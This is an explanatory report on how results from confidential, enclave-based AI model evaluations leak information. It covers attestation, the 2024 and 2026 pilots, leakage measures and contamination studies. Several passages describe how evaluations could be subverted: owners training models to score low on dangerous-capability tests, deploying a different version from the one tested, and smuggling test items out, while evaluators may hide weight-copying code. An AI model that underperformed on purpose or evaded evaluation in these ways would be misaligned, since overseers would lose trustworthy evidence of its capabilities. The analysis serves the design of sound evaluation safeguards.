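# Information leakage through the outputs of confidential AI model evaluations

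## What happens in a confidential evaluation, and what leaves the enclave?

A confidential evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which the model owner and the evaluator keep their material secret from each other. The model owner, a company or a state, wants to protect the model's inner workings. The evaluator, which may be another company, a research institute or a rival state, wants to protect its test. Both load their material into an enclave, a protected environment inside a processor that encrypts its memory and lets outsiders check which software it is running. The test runs there, and the enclave outputs a result.

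The enclave protects the model and the questions during the run, but the score depends on both, so whoever receives it learns something about each. The release is anything the enclave deliberately sends out, from a single verdict to the full text of every answer, and a more detailed release reveals more. Companies can often tolerate some of this leakage. States that test each other's models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making chemical weapons, have to assume that the other side will use any information that leaks.

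### Why each side hides what it brings

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. The other things they list that an owner has reason to hide include the architecture (the number, type and size of the model's layers), the training methods, the details of the safety measures, which would help someone trying to get around them, and versions of the model that have had no safety training. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities particularly want those versions, because a model that refuses to answer doesn't show what it could do.

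Evaluators worry about contamination, because a model that saw the test questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. This happens both accidentally and deliberately. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the reviewed papers may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4.7 million test samples in all, because researchers had submitted the data to services whose terms allowed the company to train on it.

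Another reason to keep questions about dangerous capabilities secret is that they may themselves be hazardous, or may show what a government's experts are worried about. Even the scoring method can be worth hiding. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the case of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and behaved differently during it.

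The ordinary ways of running a test expose one of these secrets. Most outside evaluators reach a proprietary model through the owner's servers, so the owner can read every question. Some owners promise not to keep logs, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. Giving the evaluator a copy of the weights protects the test but exposes the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

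### What an enclave and attestation do

Chip makers designed enclaves for cloud customers who do not want the cloud company to read their data or run a different program from the one they requested. Trask and colleagues (2026) explain how they work. During manufacture, the maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, so a technician who removed the memory modules would get scrambled data. The chip destroys that key when the enclave stops.

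Attestation lets each user check the software before sending any data. As each layer loads (firmware, operating system, application), the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the layer changes. The processor signs a report listing the fingerprints, and the user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. Each user also supplies a random number that has to appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. A fingerprint by itself doesn't show what a program does, so the software above the chip maker's closed code has to come from public source, built so that anyone who rebuilds it gets the same fingerprint.

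The guarantee still depends on trust, because it fails if the chip's secrets leak or if the chip maker and the cloud company collude. For two companies under one legal system, it is a fairly mild assumption that neither will happen. It is a much stronger assumption for a state whose rival has legal power over the chip maker.

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker, but it is much slower. With secure multi-party computation, two computers work out a result together by exchanging messages that look random to each of them. Rajore and colleagues timed this method and an enclave on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The enclave took 0.0535 seconds per test sample, against 0.0530 on an ordinary machine. The cryptographic method took about 12 seconds per sample and sent nearly 200,000 gigabytes across the network for a test of 5,153 samples. It also required both sides to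 know the model's architecture. Enclaves are the practical choice for large models for now, and the pilots below all used them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The procedure in the 2026 paper runs on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that manages who may run what on whose data. It goes like this:

1. The two sides agree to work together. The owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its test items (the questions, with their grading rules) and the code that puts them to the model.
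2. One side launches an enclave, typically on a cloud company's machines, and pays for it. This gives it one privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock asset: a fake model or fake test with the same interface as the real one. The other side downloads it and uses it to write and debug its own code.
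5. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. A party may black out portions that contain trade secrets, provided the enclave confirms that those portions call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one side or to both, as they agreed beforehand. The enclave then shuts down.

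The code that both sides approve determines what is released, so the owner can refuse an output that reveals too much when the code comes up for approval. The procedure includes no way to work out how much an output would reveal, so someone has to read the code and judge.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (a government body, since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tried an early version of a confidential evaluation in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Anthropic and the institute both approved the code, the encrypted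 assets went in, the result went only to the researcher who had started the run, and the enclave shut down and cleared what remained. With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the assets, run the model and return the result.

That tested the paperwork more than the secrecy, since nothing secret was at stake. It also left a gap in the model owner's protection, because the evaluator could see the model's full architecture. The team identified another gap for future work. The timing of messages between processors in a large cluster might reveal information about the model.

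Two years later, an evaluation used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August that two outside evaluators had tested one of Google DeepMind's Gemini Flash-Lite models inside an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

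Trask and colleagues report that the 2026 set-up fell short of the design in three ways. Running Gemini on public software layers alone would have taken a great deal of re-engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not reproduce every build of the operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the model owner, the cloud host and the party vouching for the enclave. A friendly evaluator can accept these gaps, but a hostile government could not, because each one weakens its assurance that the owner never saw the test.

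### What AVERI received

In the paper's overview diagram, the enclave sends aggregate metrics to the evaluator and then shuts down. But in the paper's account of the experiment, AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and the model's outputs, and AVERI staff graded the outputs, so they probably saw Gemini's full answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is consistent with this. According to the post, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. OpenMined does not claim that the responses were hidden from the evaluators.

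Trask and colleagues do not report scores or the number of prompts. They also state no limit on what the outputs could reveal, such as a cap on the number or length of answers, and do not say whether AVERI received the model's written reasoning or its probabilities for each word along with the text. They do not describe the grading for the Singapore run.

It seems the evaluation could have released less. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate normally uses a group of tuned models for grading, and publishes an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard. Those models could in principle also run inside the enclave, so that only grades left it. Still, there are reasons to have people read the answers. MLCommons warns that automatic grading adds noise where the criteria are subjective, and an evaluator that never sees the answers can't catch a grader's mistakes.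 The paper doesn't explain why the evaluation released more than grades.

In this case the choice probably did Google little harm. Google sells access to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so AVERI could have collected much the same answers as a paying customer, though Google would have seen its prompts. But with an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, full answers to questions about chemical weapons would give the evaluator a sample of behaviour that it could get nowhere else, and quite possibly a dangerous document.

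### Input protection and output leakage

Isaac and colleagues say the benefit of their pilot is that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the test prompts. Both guarantees are about inputs, so the output can reveal a good deal even if both hold.

The security guarantee is usually stated with an exception for the results. Rajore and colleagues write that, unless someone breaks the cryptography, no party learns anything other than the results of the computation. In their notation the test has $t$ items, and the bit $z_i$ is 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 otherwise, so the accuracy is $(z_1 + \dots + z_t)/t$. The enclave could release only the accuracy, every $z_i$, or the answers from which it computed them. The guarantee is worded the same in all three cases, because whatever the enclave releases counts as "the results".

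An enclave can leak information through its output even when it and its encryption work correctly. Trask and colleagues explain enclaves with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their balances. Both send their balance to the enclave, which announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Suppose Alice enters 3 million and the answer is "Bob". She now knows that Bob has more than 3 million, which she may not have known before. If she can run the program repeatedly, entering a false balance each time, each answer lets her halve the range in which Bob's fortune can lie. If she starts out knowing only that he has less than a billion dollars, 30 runs give her the figure to the dollar, because 2 to the power of 30 is a little over a billion.

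Shutting the program down after one answer stops Alice only if nobody agrees to start it again. Model owners have good reasons to ask for repeat evaluations, since they keep producing new versions and want to test each one.

Bucknall and colleagues' definition covers this kind of loss. They write $P_M$ for the information that the model owner wants to keep private and $I_E$ for everything the evaluator knows, and they require that the two have nothing in common ($P_M \cap I_E = \varnothing$). The same condition applies to the evaluator's private information and the owner's knowledge. The condition fails whether the evaluator copies a private fact out of memory or works it out from the answers. Read strictly, it rules out almost every useful evaluation, because the evaluator came to learn something about the model that it didn't know. In practice, the two sides have to decide how much information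 may get out, and in what form.

### Who might learn what

How much information leaks depends partly on how the parties behave. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the agreed procedure exactly but may study everything it legitimately receives. This is the curious party in the table below. A cheating party submits deceptive code, a doctored model or questions with a hidden purpose, or attacks the machine.

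| Who learns | What | By which route | If merely curious | If actively cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Weights | Enclave memory; test code that writes data out | Learns nothing while the enclave holds | Hides a copying routine in its code, or attacks the chip |
| Evaluator | Architecture | Code shown for approval; word probabilities; timing | Reads the code, as the 2024 pilot allowed | Asks for outputs that scoring does not need and works back to the model's dimensions |
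| Evaluator | Behaviour | Answers in the release | Reads the answers it received for grading | Picks questions for their value as training data and trains a copy on the answers |
| Model owner | Test items | Answers that repeat the question; hidden code; the model itself | Recognises questions in any answers it receives | Supplies code or a model that smuggles questions out |
| Model owner | Topics | Mock test; scores by category; message sizes | Infers the subject from the category names | Submits versions with one skill removed and compares scores |
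| Model owner | Pass thresholds and grading rules | Verdicts; scoring code | Notes which versions passed | Alters the model a little at a time until the verdict flips |
| Cloud host | Traces of any of these | Running time; message sizes; hardware flaws | Records what it can see from outside | Attacks the hardware, or colludes with its maker |

Some of these entries are far better documented than others. The evaluator's view of the architecture in 2024 is documented, and Bucknall and colleagues cite an attack that recovered one of a model's internal dimensions from its output probabilities. It is a supposition that a government would doctor its own model to probe a rival's test, though rival states would be unwise to ignore the possibility.

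Code approval and attestation work best against cheating that breaks the rules, such as a hidden routine that copies weights. They do much less against an evaluator that chooses its questions in bad faith. The evaluator is entitled to write its own questions, and the approved code runs as agreed even if they are designed to help copy the model. Stronger protocols force a cheating party to carry out the computation correctly, but they also accept whatever inputs that party provides.

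Hiding the test questions makes it harder for a model's owner to notice an evaluator collecting answers for purposes other than grading. When an evaluator works through the owner's servers, the owner can read the questions as they arrive and look for signs of this. Bucknall and colleagues list some assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds among the things owners want from an evaluation. Google gave up this check in the 2026 pilots, where it could not read the questions. Nothing suggests that AVERI or the Singapore institute, both partners Google had chosen, did anything but grade the answers.

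## How is leakage through a result measured?

If every useful result reveals something, the two sides need a way to measure how much. Lampson (1973) described an early form of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner, and called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a customer can show a wrong answer as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

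Both sides of a confidential evaluation are in the customer's position, because the evaluator feeds secret questions to the owner's model and the owner lets the evaluator's code handle the model's answers.

### From the bill to the test result

Lampson listed ways for a program to leak data. It could write a file that its owner reads later, or send a message. It could open and close a file in a pattern that its owner watches for, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that anyone timing the machine can detect a signal. It could also hide data in the bill for its services.

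Of the channels Lampson considered, the bill is the closest match to a test result, because the program's owner has to receive it. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating the leak takes a stricter rule, which he called masking, where the customer decides everything in the bill in advance, as a company does with a purchase order. That can't work for a test, because deciding the result in advance would make the test pointless. For hidden signals such as machine load, Lampson suggested a less strict alternative, which is to accept some leakage but limit it. The same approach suits test results.

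### Counting the possible results

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) sets out a way to quantify limits on leakage. An older standard, noninterference, requires that a program's public outputs not depend on its secrets. Smith noted that even an election tally or a password check fails this standard, and any test score fails it too.

In his measure, an adversary sees the result and gets one guess at the secret. The leak depends on how much the result improves the adversary's chance of guessing right. If the chance doubles, the leak is one bit, and each further doubling adds another. If $V$ is the chance of a correct guess before seeing the result and $V'$ is the average chance afterwards, the leak is $\log_2(V'/V)$ bits.

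Suppose the result can take $N$ values. For each value, the adversary has a best guess, and the chance that this value comes up and the guess is right is at most $V$, the chance that the best blind guess is right. Summing over the $N$ values gives $V' \le N \times V$, so the leak is at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Smith proved that the leak equals this limit when the program involves no randomness and every secret is equally likely.

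A password check has two possible results, so it leaks at most 1 bit. A two-candidate election with $k$ voters has $k+1$ possible tallies, so the tally leaks at most $\log_2(k+1)$ bits about the individual votes. With six voters, the tally raises the chance of guessing every vote correctly from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64. Similarly, the score on a test with $k$ right-or-wrong items leaks at most $\log_2(k+1)$ bits about which answers were right.

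Smith chose the single guess because the usual measure, Shannon's entropy, is an average and can hide an occasional large leak. He describes a program that publishes the whole secret one time in eight and reveals almost nothing otherwise. For a 128-bit secret, Shannon's measure puts the leak at about 16 bits. Smith's puts it at about 125 bits, because the adversary can now guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, and this is the more useful figure for someone protecting a test.

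### Adding up repeated runs

The bits from successive results add up. If one run has $N$ possible results, $r$ runs have $N^r$ possible sequences of results, so they can leak at most $\log_2 N^r = r \log_2 N$ bits. An adversary can't exceed this limit by choosing each input after seeing the earlier results. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proved that if a system has no randomness of its own, the most information an adversary can gain is the logarithm of the number of different outputs that the best strategy could lead to. Even a strategy that specifies what to submit after every possible result can't lead to more than $N^r$ sequences.

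Repeated runs can also leak far less than the sum of what each run could leak alone. Smith compares two ways of finding a secret. A wrong password guess rules out only one candidate, so 30 guesses have 31 possible outcomes and leak just under 5 bits. Asking whether the secret is larger than some number, as Alice did with Bob's fortune, can halve the candidates each time, so 30 questions leak 30 bits. A single guess or question has two possible answers and leaks at most 1 bit, so the figure for one run doesn't show how fast leakage will grow over repeated runs.

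Mestel found the same split in deterministic interactive systems with a fixed number of internal states. Their leakage grows either logarithmically with time, as with the passwords, or linearly, as with the halving. He gives an efficient algorithm for telling which, but its running time depends on the number of states, so it suits the simple scheduler he uses as an example much better than a language model.

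*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) analyzes a case that resembles reusing one test on many model versions. Users of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous messages, have to run it again when their connection breaks, and each repeat reveals more about the same sender. Kawamoto and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the total leakage from the leakage of each run, provided that the outcome of one run doesn't influence another. An owner who adjusts the model after each score breaks that condition, so for a test, the number of possible results is a safer upper limit.

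### One hundred items, twenty runs

For example, a secret test might have 100 items of about 100 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The enclave runs the test on 20 versions of a model and marks each answer right or wrong. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 65,000 takes 16 bits, so writing out the whole test takes 100 × 100 × 16 = 160,000 bits. The table compares four kinds of release, assuming each answer in a transcript is 1,000 tokens long.

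| Release | Possible values per run | Bits per run | Bits over 20 runs | Test text that 20 runs could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (pass or fail) | 2 | 1 | 20 | About 1 token |
| Whole-number score | 101 | 6.7 | 133 | About 8 tokens |
| Item-by-item marks | $2^{100}$ | 100 | 2,000 | 125 tokens, a little over one item |
| Full transcripts | $2^{1{,}600{,}000}$ | 1.6 million | 32 million | 200 copies of the test |

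Potential leakage rises sharply when an evaluation releases transcripts instead of only scores. The transcripts from one run could hold the whole test ten times over, and they could reveal much of it even if nobody deliberately hides test content in them, because models often repeat a question before answering it.

The count has to include every outcome the recipient can tell apart. If a run can also end in an error message, a verdict has three possible values and leaks up to 1.6 bits. The last column is only a rough guide, because English is predictable and an adversary could compress it. If compression shrank the test to a tenth of its length, 20 sets of marks could hold about 12 items instead of one.

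Who receives the release also matters. The table's last column concerns the model owner, who doesn't have the test. If the transcripts go only to the evaluator, as they probably did in AVERI's pilot, the test stays secret and the count instead limits what the evaluator learns about the model. The weights of even a small model are far too big to fit in the transcripts. At 16 bits per number, Llama 2 7B takes up about 112 billion bits, and the 32 million bits in 20 sets of transcripts are about 0.03% of that. But an evaluator can learn a lot about how a model behaves without its weights.

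### Output budgets

An output budget is an agreed limit on how much information may leave the enclave, counted in bits or tokens. Lampson's restricted bill was an early version. In the example, a budget of 2,000 bits would allow 20 sets of marks, 300 whole-number scores or 2,000 verdicts. One set of full transcripts would take 800 times that many bits.

The main advantage of a budget is that nobody has to understand all the code. Trask and colleagues let hidden code call only approved functions, which stops it from sending data out directly, but the code can still influence the result. For example, an evaluator's scoring routine could output a score that encodes a fact about the model. If the last step of the program is public and can only output a whole number from 0 to 100, the hidden code can convey at most 6.7 bits per run, whatever it does.

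Lampson required that a confined program remember nothing between calls, and the enclave in the 2026 procedure shuts down after releasing its result. A leakage budget covering 20 runs therefore needs a counter that survives each shutdown and that neither side can reset. The budget should also be set per secret, not per agreement. If the owner tests the same models with two evaluators who share their results, the total leakage can reach the sum of the two budgets.

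### How far the real leak can fall below the ceiling

The ceiling applies to an adversary who controls everything that could shape the result and has unlimited computing power. Smith calls this a worst-case viewpoint, since an adversary may be unable in practice to work out everything a result implies. For item-by-item marks to carry 100 bits of test text, the owner would have to submit a model built to get items right or wrong in a pattern that encodes the text. An honest model's marks mostly show which items are hard for it. If the owner submits the same model 20 times and its answers never vary, the scores are identical and together leak at most 6.7 bits instead of 133. Adding noise to scores, as differential privacy does, can also reduce the actual leak below the ceiling.

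Researchers can estimate how much a system really leaks by attacking it themselves. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli et al., 2020) describes a way to do this for systems too complicated to analyse directly. Researchers collect examples of secrets with the outputs they produced, train a program to guess the secret from the output, and use its success rate as the estimate. In the paper's experiments, when there were many possible outputs, this worked far better than counting how often each output appeared. An evaluator could use the method on honest models to see how much its scores typically reveal. But a better attacker might guess correctly more often than the trained program did. The estimate also applies only to systems like the ones that supplied the examples, so an estimate based on ordinary models gives no protection if a state doctors its model just for the test.

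The real leak can also exceed the count if information gets out by a route that nobody counted. For example, if an outsider can distinguish 1,000 different run durations, that adds about 10 bits to a one-bit verdict.

### Weighing bits by their worth

Counting bits gives each one equal weight, although one bit may matter more than all the others. A rival state may care much more about whether a model can help make a nerve agent than about 100 marks in basic chemistry.

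*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage, which uses a gain function $g(w,x)$ to specify how much an adversary gains by guessing $w$ when the secret is $x$. G-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the adversary's highest expected gain after seeing the result to the highest expected gain before seeing it. Smith's min-entropy leakage is the special case in which the gain is 1 for guessing the entire secret and 0 otherwise. Other gain functions give credit for guessing part of the secret, coming close to it, or guessing it within several tries.

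Suppose the rival state thinks it equally likely that the model can and can't help with a nerve agent, and gains 1 for judging this correctly and 0 otherwise. Its expected gain from guessing is 0.5. A verdict that settles the question raises the expected gain to 1, so the g-leakage is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. A verdict on an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry, leaves the expected gain at 0.5, so the g-leakage is $\log_2(0.5/0.5) = 0$. Either verdict would use one bit of an output budget.

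The choice of gain function also matters when a danger is rare. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of those without it. If 1 person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is still the better guess after a positive result, because the chance of cancer is still only about 9%. Smith's measure therefore gives a leak of zero. With a gain function that gives 124 times as much weight to spotting a cancer as to correctly ruling one out, the leak is 0.87 bits. Smith's measure could make a verdict on a rare and dangerous capability look harmless for the same reason.

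Even with a gain function, a ratio can mislead. The 2014 paper also describes a program that holds 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and publishes the password of one user chosen at random. For an adversary who needs every password, the chance of success rises from $2^{-10{,}000}$ to $2^{-9{,}990}$. For an adversary who needs to get into any one account, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The g-leakage is 10 bits in both cases, because both chances rose by a factor of 1,024. Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure the difference between the chances before and after publication, which is almost zero in the first case and about 0.999 in the second. If the payoffs are in money, the difference is what the attack is worth to the adversary.

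The value of a leaked test item also depends on who receives it. One question out of a thousand is little help to a model owner who wants to train on the whole test, but a rival government might learn a lot from it about what worries the evaluator's experts.

The ceiling of $\log_2 N$ still holds. Alvim and colleagues proved the Miracle Theorem, which implies that g-leakage can't exceed this ceiling for any gain function with non-negative payoffs, whatever the adversary believed beforehand. A pass/fail verdict can at most double an adversary's expected gain, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 can multiply it by at most 101. The limit also covers facts that never entered the enclave but are linked to something that did. In the classic illustration, an adversary who already knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from statistics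 about Lithuanian women. Test scores could similarly reveal something about a state's other, untested models, but no more than the ceiling allows.

For rival states, this robustness probably matters more than precision, because neither state knows the other's gain function and both may come to value information differently later. Alvim and colleagues give the example of someone's favourite dish, which may be harmless information today but could become sensitive if a later study links it to a disease. A budget based on the ceiling doesn't require either state to predict what the other will find useful. Gain functions are more useful for choosing between releases that use the same number of bits, such as a verdict on nerve agents and a verdict on chemistry in general.

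## What is a leaked test worth to the company or state being tested?

A model owner can train its model on leaked test items, so that its score no longer measures what the evaluator intended, or study the items for what they reveal about the people who wrote them. A company under test mostly cares about its score, but a state may care more about this intelligence. The intelligence leak is harder to repair, because an evaluator can replace a question that a model has memorised but can't take back what a rival government has learned.

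### How much leaked items raise a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how a leaked test affects scores by leaking one on purpose. They used MATH, a public set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems that require written solutions. They trained small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights each, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test into the training text. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

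MATH is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its training text. One hundred copies of the 100-item secret test from the earlier example would add only a million tokens. Whether 100 copies would be enough for a large commercial model is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one benchmark, and they warn that their thresholds may shift at larger scale.

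The models had memorised the problems without learning to solve them. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, also exposed the memorisation. Increasing it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator can build both checks into its test code.

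A developer determined to cheat could probably get past the rewording check by training on many variants of each leaked item. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can lead a model to the right answer even after developers have removed the exact questions. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test this, and their models were too small to show how a capable model would combine memory with real skill.

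Evaluators could also look for contamination in the model's word probabilities. In the same experiment, with a single copy of the test in their training data, almost all the models gave the reference solutions higher probabilities than the researchers projected for any amount of clean training. But the owner may withhold those probabilities to protect the model's architecture.

For commercial models, the best recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a question from a public test and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write the next questions in the test with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One output reproduced a typing error from the original. The researchers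 counted an item as leaked only if the question, its options and its answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval (coding) items leaked | GSM8K (school maths) items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
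| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The corrected averages are rough, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items even without seeing them, and because the strict matching rule misses paraphrases. The study also can't show whether anyone put the tests into the training data on purpose.

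Leaked grading rules have a value of their own. Qin and colleagues ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose graders apply checks that the model never sees. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model's reasoning included a rule from the hidden checks that was not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one task, the model cited a prohibition it had not been given, chose its formula accordingly and got a result within the range that the hidden check accepted. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact figures may be off.

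Leaked items don't always raise a score. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public set of brain scans in which 460 test images also appeared in the training data. Removing them left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged, possibly because the duplicated images were no easier than the rest. According to the paper, this doesn't validate the dataset, because other leaks remained, such as scans from the same patients in both the training and test sets. An evaluator that removes the items it knows have leaked and gets the same score therefore hasn't shown that its test is sound.

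### Tests that the owner wants to fail

These studies all concern tests on which a high score is good, but a model's owner usually wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes possible agreements that would require states to test their models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them widely. A rule might require a model to score below a set limit, and a state bound by it would gain from a leaked test by training its model to score low on it.

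Deliberately lowering a score may take less information than raising one by memorisation, which requires the test items. The owner may only need to know the topics, because it can train the model to answer poorly on a whole subject and keep another version that answers well. Rewording the questions wouldn't expose this. None of the contamination studies above measured how much leaked items help to lower a score, so this is an inference.

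The owner could also cheat more easily than Volkswagen did with its emissions software. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, AI developers usually know when a test is taking place and keep control of the system, so they probably don't need software to detect the test. They can submit one version for testing and deploy another, unless the evaluator can check that the two are the same.

Even knowing which statistic the evaluator uses can help a model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier judged by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. An owner who knows this can make the classifier flag almost everything, which raises that rate but ruins its performance on everything else.

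### What a test suite reveals about its author

A dangerous-capability test is a list of its author's worries, written by experts in the subject. The table shows what a rival would gain from four kinds of leak, using the example of a secret suite of 100 items on five topics.

| What leaks | Size of the leak | Use in gaming the test | What it reveals about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one item, with its grading rule | About 1,600 bits | Train the model to pass or fail the item | A method it fears, a step it thinks hard, a fact it knows |
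| Topic mix | 22 bits | Train the model up or down on a subject | How it ranks its fears |
| Number of items | 10 bits, if there could be up to about 1,000 | Work out how many answers have to change | How precisely it can measure, and how much effort it has spent |
| Pass mark, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | Aim just short of the line | How much help from a model it will tolerate |

The text of a test question reveals the most. Its author had to know the answer, so if the answer has never been published, the question shows that the author's government knows it. The question may also teach a rival the answer. Even the wrong options in a multiple-choice question can be useful, because good question writers choose mistakes that people really make, and a weapons programme could learn which ones to avoid. Test writers also tend to ask about the steps where an amateur would get stuck, so a set of questions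 shows where the author thinks the obstacles are.

The topic mix takes only 22 bits to convey, because there are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 items among five topics. But it could be worth more to an intelligence service than the full text of one dull item. If 40 of the 100 items concern attacks on power grids, a rival learns where the test's author feels exposed. Reading much into a missing topic is riskier, because the author may think the subject is harmless, may think models can't yet help with it, or may have left it out to avoid showing an interest.

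A rival can learn a good deal about a test, though little about weapons, from the number of items in it. If a model has an even chance of answering each item correctly, its score on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points on 1,000 items. A rival that knows the test is small therefore knows that modest changes in its model will be hard to distinguish from chance variation, and that ten leaked items would be a fifth of a 50-item test.

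The pass mark shows what level of capability the test's author considers dangerous, and perhaps the point at which it would protest or respond. Between states, this may be the hardest thing to hide, because if an agreement sets a maximum score, both sides know the number they negotiated. But a limit of 60 reveals little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions are, so keeping the questions secret also hides much of what the limit means.

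*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) offers a partial check on this reasoning. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and rates the security risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. It notes that the threat models behind a test could help attackers choose targets, but rates that risk as low, and it places evaluation data and results among the access types with the lowest overall risk. The ratings cover independent companies and researchers testing commercial models and exclude government evaluators, so they fit a company worried about criminals better than a government worried about another government. They are also expert judgements, which the report calls indicative.

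### How governments and companies handle sensitive questions

One approach is to publish a test without the dangerous parts. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats. The developers wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and filtered out sensitive material before release. Anyone who has trained a model since then could have used the benchmark.

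The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, shared some of its knowledge with a single company, Anthropic. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that after a year of such tests, the agency drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development. Anthropic used this work to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmless nuclear questions from worrying ones.

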